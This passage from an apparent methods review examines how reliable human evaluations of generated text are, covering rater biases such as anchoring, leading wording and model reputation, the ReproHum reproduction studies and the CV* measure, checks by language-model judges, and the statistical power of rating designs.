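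*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker tendency in three large collections of preferences, where the preferred answers endorsed the user's view somewhat more on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Many requests also contain no opinion to agree with, which would dilute the effect. The danger for the bank is greatest if customers rate answers to their own questions. A customer who believes that early repayment is always wise may give a high rating to a chatbot that agrees, while a hired rater with no stake in the matter may rate it lower.

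Tone, length and flattery can still sway raters when every rater sees both systems' answers and the systems' names are hidden, because each system's answers keep their style. Some operators of public votes adjust for style statistically, but the bank could first measure how much style affects its own raters. It could show them pairs like those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, then multiply any effect by the difference in style between the chatbots, as in the rule above.

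### Severity, order and anchors

Differences in severity between raters are easier to handle, because they cancel out when every rater scores every system equally often. In the simulations with professional translators, this balance made results more repeatable.

This design only removes severity that is the same for every system. If Ruth particularly dislikes chatbot A's chatty style, she will still mark A down when she sees both chatbots equally often. More raters would help if their dislikes differ, but not if most of them share hers. The statistical model that Cong and colleagues fitted to summary ratings cannot account for such dislikes either, because it gives each rater a single severity for all summaries. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's results, a rater's estimated severity often varied from one source of summaries to another, though some of this variation is noise because many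 of the estimates come from small samples.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also propose flagging the raters with the most extreme estimates and retraining them. This rule would have flagged one of their 15 raters, who kept to the middle of the scale for many of the sources. That habit shrinks the differences between systems without reversing them, if the rater sees all the systems. A rule that flags a fixed percentage of raters will always flag someone, however good the group is, so a flag should lead to a closer look at the ratings, not automatic dismissal.

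When raters compare two texts, they might favour the one on the left or the one they read first. This effect seems to be small in people. *MTalk-Bench* reports a position effect of −1.76 for human judges and 4.74 for one of Google's models. *Flex-Judge* (2025), which covers judges of text, images and other media, also found that people were less drawn to one position than the automatic judges it tested, and more willing to declare a tie. In the choice between three chatbots, which one people tried first made no detectable difference. Researchers should still randomise positions, because it takes almost no effort and any position effect then cancels on average.

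The order of texts across a whole session can matter more, because earlier texts set the standard for later ones. This may have lowered the English teachers' scores for GPT-2's stories, which they read last. Mixing the two kinds of story would have removed the problem.

A reference text can also influence raters' scores. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this with 77 crowd workers, who scored the readability and coherence of replies from three early chatbots on a scale with no fixed upper limit. Some workers also saw a standard reply with a score of 100. Psychologists call such a starting value an anchor, because people tend to keep their estimates close to it.

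When workers answered both questions on one screen, the anchor raised the average readability score from 65 to 83 and agreement on readability, measured by the intraclass correlation, from 0.74 to 0.92. An influence that pulls everyone towards the same number can therefore make raters look more reliable. This is a reason for caution about methods such as RankME, which give raters a reference sentence with a fixed score. But a shared reference may also improve ratings by helping people use the scale in the same way. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the standard reply and its score together, so they could not tell which caused the changes.

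Asking one question per screen, rather than all of them together, cut the anchor's effect on the average score from 14 points to 8. Without an anchor, agreement on readability was higher with separate screens (0.87 against 0.74), but agreement on coherence was much lower (0.15 against 0.76). Each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so these differences may not recur. An anchor that raises every system's score equally does not change the ranking, but an anchor could favour one system if the reference text resembled that system's style.

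Tired raters probably judge less carefully, but there is little direct evidence of this for generated text. Santhanam and colleagues' workers took 57 minutes on average to score 50 sets of replies, and those who took longer than average mostly agreed with each other less. They could have been tired, but they could equally have found the task harder. The usual precautions are to limit each person's workload and to randomise the order of the texts, so that no system's answers always come last. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each person three judgments per study, while Hosking and colleagues allowed up to 200.

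### The wording of the question

Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, argue that the way researchers phrase a question can favour their own system. Their example, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", implies that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare in fluency. Only eight of the 51 studies with human evaluation in their sample of papers from 2019 and 2020 reported their questions, so readers could not check the others for leading wording.

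Instructions can favour a system too. Suppose a researcher has built a program that makes sentences more formal, and the program ends every sentence with a full stop. If the instructions tell raters that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks, raters can work out which answers the researcher hopes they will prefer, and paid crowd workers have a reason to choose those answers. After months of reading the program's output, the researcher might also unknowingly choose example sentences for the instructions that resemble it.

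Schoch and colleagues made up these examples, and their paper is an opinion piece, so it doesn't show how often such things happen or how much they change results. The best evidence they cite is an experiment from outside text generation, in which Dell and colleagues (2012) found that people tended to prefer whichever of two products they knew the interviewer had developed, even when it was the worse one. The dress-code experiment also shows that wording can change a verdict.

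Randomising positions cancels the effect of the leading question about sentence A, because each system supplies sentence A half the time and both benefit equally from the suggestion. The instruction about full stops still favours the same system wherever its sentences appear. Researchers can deal with this by having someone who has not seen the outputs write the instructions, and by publishing the exact wording so that others can check it for hints.

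### Knowing which system wrote the text

Raters may also judge a text by what they believe about its author. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which people gave texts lower ratings when they were labelled as AI-generated, regardless of quality. The 2026 paper's own experiment concerns a belief that is now more common, that one AI model is better than another.

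Each of 162 American participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT series and three from Anthropic's Claude series. They first saw a web page describing a model from the same series, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they would use. For another third it described a stronger model, so theirs was oversold, and for the rest it described a weaker one, so theirs was undersold. Everyone then used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. They rated the chatbot before and after these tasks.

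| Before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Ratings from the oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence, which are usually considered small to medium differences. Most of the difference in intelligence ratings came from underselling. Ratings in the oversold group were not significantly higher than those in the group given an accurate description.

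Morabito and colleagues report that the groups' ratings moved closer together after the tasks but still differed. The remaining gap is less certain than the gap before use, because the paper tabulates no significance test for it. Although the descriptions changed people's opinions of the model, they had no significant effect on the quality of what people produced. The model's true strength did have a significant effect on quality.

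The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that ratings reflect expectations more than performance. The claim is based on how much each participant's opinion changed during the session. That change was almost unrelated to the quality of the person's work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, where 1 would be a perfect match), but closely related to whether the chatbot had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

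This comparison is not quite fair. People whose opinion of a chatbot has just risen will tend to report that it exceeded their expectations, so the second relation is partly built in. The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such noise pulls a coefficient towards zero, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same scores distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. The experiment is good evidence that reputation affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it matters more than performance.

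Reputation is especially harmful in a comparison because its effect doesn't cancel out. If the bank's raters know that A comes from a famous company and B from an unknown one, the famous name affects all of A's ratings and none of B's, so its full effect goes into the result. The remedy is blinding, or hiding from raters which system wrote each answer. When raters chat with the system, blinding has to start before the first message, because expectations also change the conversation. In the acronym task, people with oversold models sent more and shorter messages than people with undersold ones.

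Morabito and colleagues recommend blinding but did not test it, and they note that users may recognise a model from its answers. This is plausible, because some frequent chatbot users can identify machine-written articles very accurately. The bank could remove obvious clues, such as a chatbot giving its name, and ask raters at the end to guess which company made each system. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

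### Getting raters to find the errors

Blinding and balanced designs don't solve the problem of confident answers that contain errors. One remedy is to ask about errors separately, so that a pleasant style can't offset a false statement in a single score. Marking errors improved agreement among professional translators. But Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, who also answered separate questions about errors, still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did and let relevance affect their judgements of factual accuracy.

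Asking raters about errors can also affect their overall scores. In the same study, the people who marked errors also gave an overall score, and their scores matched the error marks more closely than did those of the group that had not looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the questions drew raters' attention to certain faults. Part of the closer match would have appeared anyway, because people who miss an error when marking tend to miss it when scoring too. To be safe, the bank could get its overall scores from people who have not seen the list of errors.

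Telling raters to check claims against sources is not enough to prevent missed factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told raters to use Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of texts. Median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Nobody can check many facts in that time while also looking for several other kinds of error. The bank would do better to give raters its current price list, require them to copy out the line that supports or contradicts each claim, and pay for the extra time. It could also show them the claims without the rest of the answer, to hide its tone and any irrelevant material.

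The bank can plant errors to test whether these changes work. Its staff could write a confident and a hesitant version of each answer, put the same 20 false statements in both sets, and show each rater only one version of each answer. If raters catch 11 of the errors in the hesitant versions and 5 in the confident ones, their accuracy ratings will favour the chatbot that sounds more confident.

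## Can a published evaluation be repeated, and does it give the same result?

The most direct way to test an evaluation's reliability is to reproduce it, which means running it again as close to the original as possible but usually with new raters. To reproduce the bank's study, another team would need the twenty chatbot answers, the rating form and its instructions, a description of the raters and a record of who scored what. Belz, Thomson and colleagues observe in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers in language processing almost never check whether a human evaluation would support the same conclusions a second time. Those who try often can't get the materials.

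### Looking for studies to repeat

In the ReproHum project, labs in several countries rerun human evaluations to learn what makes some more reproducible than others. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the project's first step, a search for suitable studies, in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They searched a leading conference and a leading journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants".

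| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The search found the paper | 177 |
| The paper contained a suitable evaluation | 116 |
| The authors answered an email | 45 |
| The authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| The team could establish every detail it needed | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of the 116, and the type of rater was unclear in 37. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was usually because they had left their position, often a graduate student one, and nobody had kept the files.

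The last 15 papers, 13% of the 116, are those whose evaluations a determined outside team could repeat. This percentage doesn't measure how many evaluations are sound, since an author who ignored the emails may have run an excellent study. The team had also already excluded evaluations that would cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments or that needed specialists such as doctors, so the 116 don't include the studies that are hardest to repeat.

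The team picked six experiments from these papers and, while preparing to rerun them, found mistakes in five. Some published figures were wrong and made systems look better or worse than they were. A procedure meant to shuffle the texts had not shuffled them. One paper reported that all raters had done the same amount of work, but the files showed very different amounts. One group had barred raters who failed an improvised attention check but kept the ratings they had already given.

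The team was still finding problems when it published. In a blog post, *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, project co-leader Reiter (2023) reported that every experiment the team had examined closely had flaws in its execution. Thomson, Reiter and Belz returned to these flaws in a 2024 journal article. In *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, Reiter (2024) attributed them to a research culture that puts too little emphasis on running and reporting experiments carefully, and suspected that automatic evaluations may be just as bad.

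Six experiments are too few to show how common such mistakes are. This sample may well make the field look better than it is, though, because all six experiments came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them.

Some mistakes leave it unclear what the original result was. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe a study in which three raters ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. Two labs recalculated the study's averages from the raw responses, and their figures matched neither the published ones nor each other.

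Other studies depend on choices that nobody else can copy. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes a study in which three raters all scored the first ten dialogues, and the researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" rater, without explaining what kind of experience they meant. When the labs repeating the study kept each rater's scores in turn, the ranking of the systems sometimes changed.

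### What papers leave out, and a form for recording it

Reporting is still poor in recent papers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. They looked for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret each evaluation.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What quality the raters judged | 98% |
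| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | About 50% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The typical evaluation had three raters and 170 texts.

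The figures are approximate. On yes-or-no questions about five trial papers, the three assistants who helped with the reading matched the lead researchers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The readers also gave credit for any information, however vague, so reporting is probably worse than the figures in the table. The 46% figure for reporting agreement is well above the 18% that Amidei and colleagues found in 2019. Practice may have improved, although the two surveys covered different conferences.

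The proposed remedy is a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), which Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. Researchers fill in one sheet for each experiment, meaning one set of comparable systems tested in one design. The questions cover how the researchers chose the outputs, who the raters were, what training they had, what they saw on the screen, and how their answers were checked and processed. Researchers also record what quality the raters judged and how, which helps with the confusion over names such as "fluency". *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can complete most of the form before the study starts, which gives them a record of their plan from before they knew the results.

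A completed sheet would have saved ReproHum many emails, but Belz and colleagues (2023) found that authors could believe they had answered every question while their descriptions remained open to misreading. They suggest asking an outsider to fill in the sheet and seeing where that person gets stuck. Even a clear description can be wrong, because it records what the researchers believe they did. If a script fails to shuffle the texts and nobody notices, the researchers will still tick the box for random order. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) proposes automating as many of the steps as is practical, because many mistakes come from doing them by hand. A bug in a shared program would affect every study that used it, but more people would be likely to notice it.

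### How the project reruns a study

Most of the reproductions come from a series of shared tasks, in which research groups work separately on a common problem set by the organisers. The series was called ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025. ReproHum's partner labs did most of the work in the later rounds.

The project team originally planned a controlled experiment in which two labs would repeat each study under the same conditions. If their results were close, further rounds would change the number of raters or the difficulty of the task. The team found too few usable studies for this, so it decided instead to standardise the studies, correct any mistakes in them and have two labs run each one.

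A lab reruns the ratings for only one criterion on one set of texts. It gets the original materials from the organisers, fills in a HEDS sheet and sets raters' pay by a common rule. It must not contact the original authors or discuss the work with the other lab. If the materials leave something unclear, the labs suggest solutions and the organisers choose one for both to use. In the first rounds, the organisers tried to recover every detail, but they came to think that a good evaluation's results should hold despite minor differences. That seems right, because a result that depends on a detail nobody thought worth recording is little use to anyone else.

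The labs compare the old and new results using the measures in *QRA++* (Belz, 2025), which distinguishes four kinds of result.

| Kind of result | Example from the bank's study | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Chatbot A's average accuracy | CV* |
| A set of scores | The averages of all the chatbots | Correlation |
| Labels on pieces of text | Sentences marked as errors | Kappa or alpha |
| A finding | A is more accurate than B | Share of system pairs that keep their order |

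### Working out CV*

CV* is a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a set of measurements divided by their average. It measures how far the scores from different runs are apart, so lower is better. Because most studies have only one or two reproductions, the formula includes corrections for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of runs, including the original, m is the average of their scores, and s* is the corrected standard deviation.

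Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, apply it to a study by Yao and colleagues from 2022. Yao's team had built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories, and five raters had scored their readability from 1 to 5. The system averaged 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 with five new raters. The calculation goes as follows:

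1. Subtract 1 from both scores so that the scale starts at 0. This gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Average them, which gives 3.28.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 0.608.
4. Divide this by 0.798, because a standard deviation from only two values tends to be too small. The result is 0.762.
5. Divide 0.762 by 3.28, multiply by 1.125 (the value of 1 + 1/(4n) for two runs) and express the answer as a percentage. CV* is 26.14.

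Without the first step, CV* would be about 20, and the same opinions would seem more reproducible on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 4. With only two runs, CV* is almost equal to the difference between the scores divided by their average, which here is 0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2%.

The organisers describe a CV* of up to about 10 as good, 10 to 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. They based these bands on the reproductions they had collected, so the labels show how an evaluation compares with others, but not whether it is precise enough for a particular decision.

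### Why the measures can disagree

By these labels Yao's evaluation was only moderately reproducible, yet its ranking of the systems was identical in both runs.

| Source of the questions and answers | Original average | New average | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao's system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| An existing system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The new raters scored everything lower, by 0.57 to 0.94 points. They may simply have been stricter, like Ruth in the bank's study. A general shift like this raises CV* but does not change the order, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.99. The shift would matter to the bank only if it needed an absolute score, for example because it had promised its regulator an average accuracy of at least 4.

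CV* also depends on the size of the scores. A difference of half a point gives a CV* of about 14 when the average is 3.5 points above the bottom of the scale, and about 50 when the average is 1 point above it. This is a particular problem for counts of rare errors. In one study, raters counted how many facts in a sentence were supported by its source data and how many were contradicted. CV* was 11.88 for the supported facts and 84.78 for the contradicted ones. The raters may have found contradictions harder to judge, but a low average count would also raise CV*.

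CV* can also be low when a reproduction has failed. A 2021 study by Bai and colleagues used best-worst scaling on sets of four summaries. The scores run from −1, for a system that raters always picked as worst, to 1, for one they always picked as best. Across the four systems they add up to about zero, so a stricter group of raters can't lower them all. Moving the scale to start at 0 adds 1 to every score, which lowers CV* by making the differences between the original and repeated scores small compared with their average.

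A CV* from one kind of score is a poor guide to a CV* from another. If the new raters had picked at random, so that all four systems scored 0, the reproduction would have found no difference between the systems. Yet the mean CV* would have been about 16, which is better than the 25.85 for Yao's study. If the new raters had exactly reversed the original ranking, the mean CV* would have been about 31, barely in the "poor" band. The actual mean was 1.08, so this reproduction was very close to the original.

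### Close matches and failures in 2025

The 2025 round reran six experiments. In the table, a pair of systems keeps its order if the same system scored better in both runs.

| Original study | What raters judged | Raters per run | Mean CV* | System pairs that kept their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original | 120 in each new run | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both new runs |
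| Yao and colleagues | Readability, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | The better of two summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| August and colleagues | Whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The match for Hosking and Lapata's paraphrases is particularly convincing because two labs reproduced the results separately. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, ran one of the reproductions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both reproductions, while the worst scored −39 in the original and −46 and −45 in the reproductions. Two labs also confirmed every rank in a later paraphrasing study with a very similar design.

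A CV* of around 4 is low even for an automatic measure. Belz compared eight runs of an automatic measure applied to essay-scoring programs and found a mean CV* of 10.95. The runs differed in test data and software, but the mean was still 8.7 among the four that shared the same data and random seed.

August and colleagues' study turned out very differently. Two raters checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms and could look things up online. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with two new raters, who each judged 300 definitions.

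| System | Both original raters found an error | Both new raters found an error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original raters found large differences between the systems, but the new raters found almost none. When the researchers instead counted a definition as wrong if either rater objected, the new figure was 78% for all three systems.

This could not have been predicted from inter-rater agreement. The published percentages imply that the original two raters gave the same verdict on about 80% of definitions (kappa about 0.6) and the new two on about 76% (kappa a little under 0.5). The raters within each pair agreed moderately well, but the two pairs disagreed about the systems. This may be because the new pair counted trivial inaccuracies as errors, which would hide a difference in serious ones.

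Results for the same three systems were more reproducible on fluency. Two other labs repeated August and colleagues' fluency ratings, also with two raters each, and both ranked the systems in the original order. A study can therefore be reproducible on one criterion and not on another. Belz reports an even sharper contrast in a study of texts about readers' reactions to news headlines. When that study was repeated, two of three system pairs kept their order for social acceptability, with a mean CV* of about 10, but the whole ranking for overall quality was reversed.

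When a new lab repeated Reif and colleagues' evaluation, the system that had originally scored highest came last. Its average fell from 90 to 46, while the averages of the other five fell by 10 to 21 points. Five of the six original averages were between 85 and 91, so some changes in ranking were likely, but stricter rating overall can't explain a drop of 44 points for one system. The original paper showed the scores only in a bar chart, so the new lab worked them out by counting pixels. This method was accurate to within 0.3%, so measurement error can't explain the drop either.

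One lab confirmed the winner in Gu and colleagues' study, and the other reversed the result, but only narrowly, with average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46 for the two systems. Counting how many pairs of systems keep their order gives a difference of 0.03 the same weight as a difference of 0.5. Calling this a failed reproduction would require knowing how much each average could vary by chance.

Sometimes the two labs get different results. In the 2024 round, four raters in each run scored how informative meeting summaries were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human-written summaries averaged 4.70 in the original study, 4.60 in one reproduction and 2.40 in the other. The correlation with the original study's averages was 0.99 for the first reproduction and 0.01 for the second. A researcher who had seen only one of these reproductions would have misjudged how dependable the method is. Belz therefore calculates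 CV* from all the runs together instead of treating the original as the standard.

### Which evaluations reproduce best?

In the 2025 report, Belz and colleagues list the mean CV* for 26 criteria from 18 papers whose evaluations labs had rerun since 2023. They note that the original and repeat results tended to be closer in studies with more raters, fewer possible answers or relative judgments. The table gives comparisons derived from their figures.

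| Feature | Evaluations with the feature | Evaluations without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 13 of 14 had a CV* below 23 | 4 of 12 |
| Three or fewer possible answers | 7 of 17 had a CV* below 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Relative judgments, compared with direct ratings | Average CV* 16.35 | Average CV* 23.06 |

The pattern for the number of raters is the strongest, which makes sense because one unusual person can change the result of a study with two raters but hardly affects the average of a hundred. But a study with three raters had a CV* below 10 on all three of its criteria, and the count of contradicted facts was badly reproduced, the only evaluation with many raters that was.

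The advantage of relative judgments is much less certain. They had a lower average CV* than direct ratings but a higher median, 20.48 against 18.16. Direct ratings had the higher average because of two studies, one on errors in scientific definitions and one on meeting summaries. Without them, the direct-rating average would fall to about 14.5. Those studies had only two and four raters, so their poor results may have had little to do with the form of the question. Relative scores that add up to zero also get a lower CV* for arithmetical reasons, as Bai's study shows.

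These are all associations, not proven causes. Nobody assigned the features to the studies at random, and the features tend to occur together. Researchers who ask crowd workers for simple preferences usually recruit many of them, while those who ask for careful fact-checking often use two or three people. The studies also evaluated different systems, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the systems are far apart in quality. The 26 criteria are not independent either, because several come from the same paper and the same raters.

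Belz and colleagues suspect that mentally demanding tasks reproduce less well, which fits the result for scientific definitions. Making a question easier might therefore improve reproducibility, but the question may then no longer measure what the researcher wants to know. To find out what causes good reproducibility, researchers would have to evaluate the same texts while randomly varying the number of raters or the form of the question, and run each version several times. ReproHum's original plan included such comparisons.

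The sample is also selective. It contains only studies whose authors kept their materials and agreed to take part, and the initial search excluded expensive studies and those with highly specialised raters. Most of the systems date from before 2023, so the results give little direct evidence about ratings of long answers from current chatbots.

### Can language models settle a disagreement?

When one reproduction confirms a study and another contradicts it, the organisers have no obvious way to choose between them. In 2025 they began asking language models to rate the same texts. They use as many different models as each text had raters, give them the raters' instructions with minimal changes, and combine the scores as the original study did. They then check which human results the models' scores resemble.

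*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (2025) used language models to check sets of three human evaluations, each made up of an original and two reproductions that contradicted each other. In each set, the models' results agreed strongly with one another and with one reproduction, and disagreed strongly with the other reproduction. The paper requires this whole pattern for the method to be used, so the models' results do not count if they disagree with one another. *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) also reports that models given instructions written for people matched the results of human evaluations better than human raters did.

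The organisers applied the method to three experiments in 2025, with these results:

| Study | Agreement between models and original | Agreement between models and reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues | 3 of 3 system pairs | 1 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 with one lab, 0 of 1 with the other |
| Reif and colleagues | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The models' results clearly matched the original ranking of the systems that wrote scientific definitions. They found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, compared with 16%, 33% and 67% in the original study. Their results also agreed with the original study of Gu's summaries, but this is weak evidence against the reproduction, because the models' average ranks for the two systems were 1.33 and 1.35, an even smaller difference than in the reproduction. For Reif's sentences, the models gave the disputed system 66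 points, which is about halfway between the human averages of 90 and 46 and does not clearly support either one.

The main objection is that language models share biases. Developers train them on much of the same text and often on similar human preferences, so the judgments of five models are not independent. If all five overrate confident or elaborate answers, their judgments will favour the results of whichever group of raters has the same bias. Requiring the models to agree does not guard against this, because a shared bias makes them agree more. The original paper, including its results, may also be in the models' training data.

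Belz and colleagues caution that the reproduction on the losing side of the vote may have been well run but had unusual raters. If the criterion is how clear or enjoyable a text is, those raters may represent part of the audience, and a vote by models gives no reason to discount them. The method also risks circularity, because researchers use human ratings to check automatic judges. If language models help decide which human ratings to believe, the ratings will tend to make the models look good.

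The method is therefore more useful for deciding which results need another look than for deciding which are right. A third human reproduction would give independent evidence, though it costs more. For factual questions, researchers can also check the facts. Florescu and colleagues had specialists judge the definitions in medicine and physics. If specialists recorded a source for each error they found, others could check whether the original raters had missed errors or the new ones had been too strict.

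## How many raters and how many texts does a sound comparison need?

Among the reproductions, evaluations with more raters tended to give closer results, but they also differed in other ways. A researcher can calculate how much extra raters and texts would help before paying any raters.

Suppose the bank can afford 300 judgments. For each one, a rater scores both chatbots' answers to a question, and the staff record the difference between the two scores. The bank could use 300 questions with one judgment each or 100 questions with three, and it could divide the work among three raters or thirty.

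### Three sources of error

Each recorded difference is a sum:

difference = A's true lead + question effect + rater's leaning + noise

A's true lead is its average lead over all the questions customers might ask and all the raters the bank might hire. The question effect arises because A does better on some questions than on others. The leaning is how much more one rater favours A than other raters do, perhaps because that rater likes A's style. Ruth's harshness lowers both scores equally, so it is not in the sum.

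Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by the number of quantities. With N questions, K ratings of each question and R raters who share the work equally, the study averages N question effects, N × K pieces of noise and R leanings:

variance of the measured lead = item variance / N + residual variance / (N × K) + rater-by-system variance / R

Suppose that the item and residual variances are both 1 and that raters' leanings don't differ. With 300 questions rated once, the variance of the estimate is 1/300 + 1/300, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.082 points. With 100 questions rated three times, the variance is 1/100 + 1/300 and the standard error is 0.115. New questions help more because they average out question effects as well as noise, while repeat ratings average out only noise.

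Suppose that leanings do differ, with a variance of only 0.05, and that the bank has three raters. This adds 0.05/3 to the variance of the estimate, and the standard error for 300 questions rises from 0.082 to 0.153. Sharing the same 300 judgments among thirty people would bring it down to 0.091. Keeping the three raters and adding a million questions would only bring it down to 0.129, because the same three leanings affect every question.

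The case for one rating per question also assumes that questions cost nothing. If preparing a question costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per question, K, is roughly √(c × residual variance / item variance). If the two variances are equal and a question costs nine times as much as a rating, this gives three ratings per question. Some questions also need ratings from several people, or researchers can't measure agreement.

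### Three raters and eight models

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers score how well emoji summaries by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. Every rater scored every summary from 1 to 5. Under the usual statistical test, which treats the sentences as a sample but not the raters, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When the researchers treated the raters as a sample too, no pair did.

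The published variances imply that raters' leanings towards particular models alone gave the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.21 points, which scoring more sentences would not have reduced. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but it would have come first without one of the raters and last without another. Summary length was part of the reason, as one rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer summaries.

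Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 with these sentences would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences. Even 27 may be too few, because they seem to treat the whole spread between the models' averages as real, although disagreement among three raters could easily have produced it.

The usual test is still right if the bank only wants to know which chatbot its own three advisers prefer, because their leanings are part of what it wants to measure. If it wants to draw conclusions about advisers in general, it has to treat the three as a sample. The stricter test doesn't show that the eight models are equally good, since three raters could not have revealed a moderate difference.

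### The chance of detecting a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned early on that many human evaluations fall short. In their simplest example, 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people will detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but one of 25 will detect it only about 30% of the time.

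For ratings, they estimated the variances from several large datasets, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In their high-variance case, which was typical of most of these datasets, the standard deviation was 0.11 for leanings, 0.14 for item effects and 0.26 for the noise in one score. Suppose one system's true lead is 0.1, which is 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and three raters score both systems' outputs for 100 texts. The power is then roughly as follows:

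1. Leanings contribute 0.11² / 3 = 0.00403 to the variance.
2. Item effects contribute 0.14² / 100 = 0.00020.
3. Noise contributes 2 × 0.26² / 300 = 0.00045. The 2 is there because each difference contains the noise of two scores.
4. The total is 0.00468, so the standard error is 0.068.
5. A result is significant if the measured lead is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.134.
6. The true lead is only 1.46 standard errors, so the measured lead will reach 0.134 about 31% of the time.

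The same calculation for other designs gives these results:

| Raters | Texts | Ratings of each output | Ratings per system | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 31% |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 32% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 35% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 72% |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 67% |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 91% |

With three raters, collecting ten times as many texts and ratings barely increases the power, while spreading 300 ratings over thirty people nearly triples it. The figures for three raters are also too high, because a proper test requires a larger lead when it estimates raters' leanings from so few people. The typical recent evaluation in Mei and colleagues' survey, with three raters and 170 texts, would have no more power than the designs in the first three rows.

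Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the first design, the measured lead has to be at least 0.134 to be significant, so any significant result in favour of the better system overstates its true lead of 0.1 by at least a third. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated differences.

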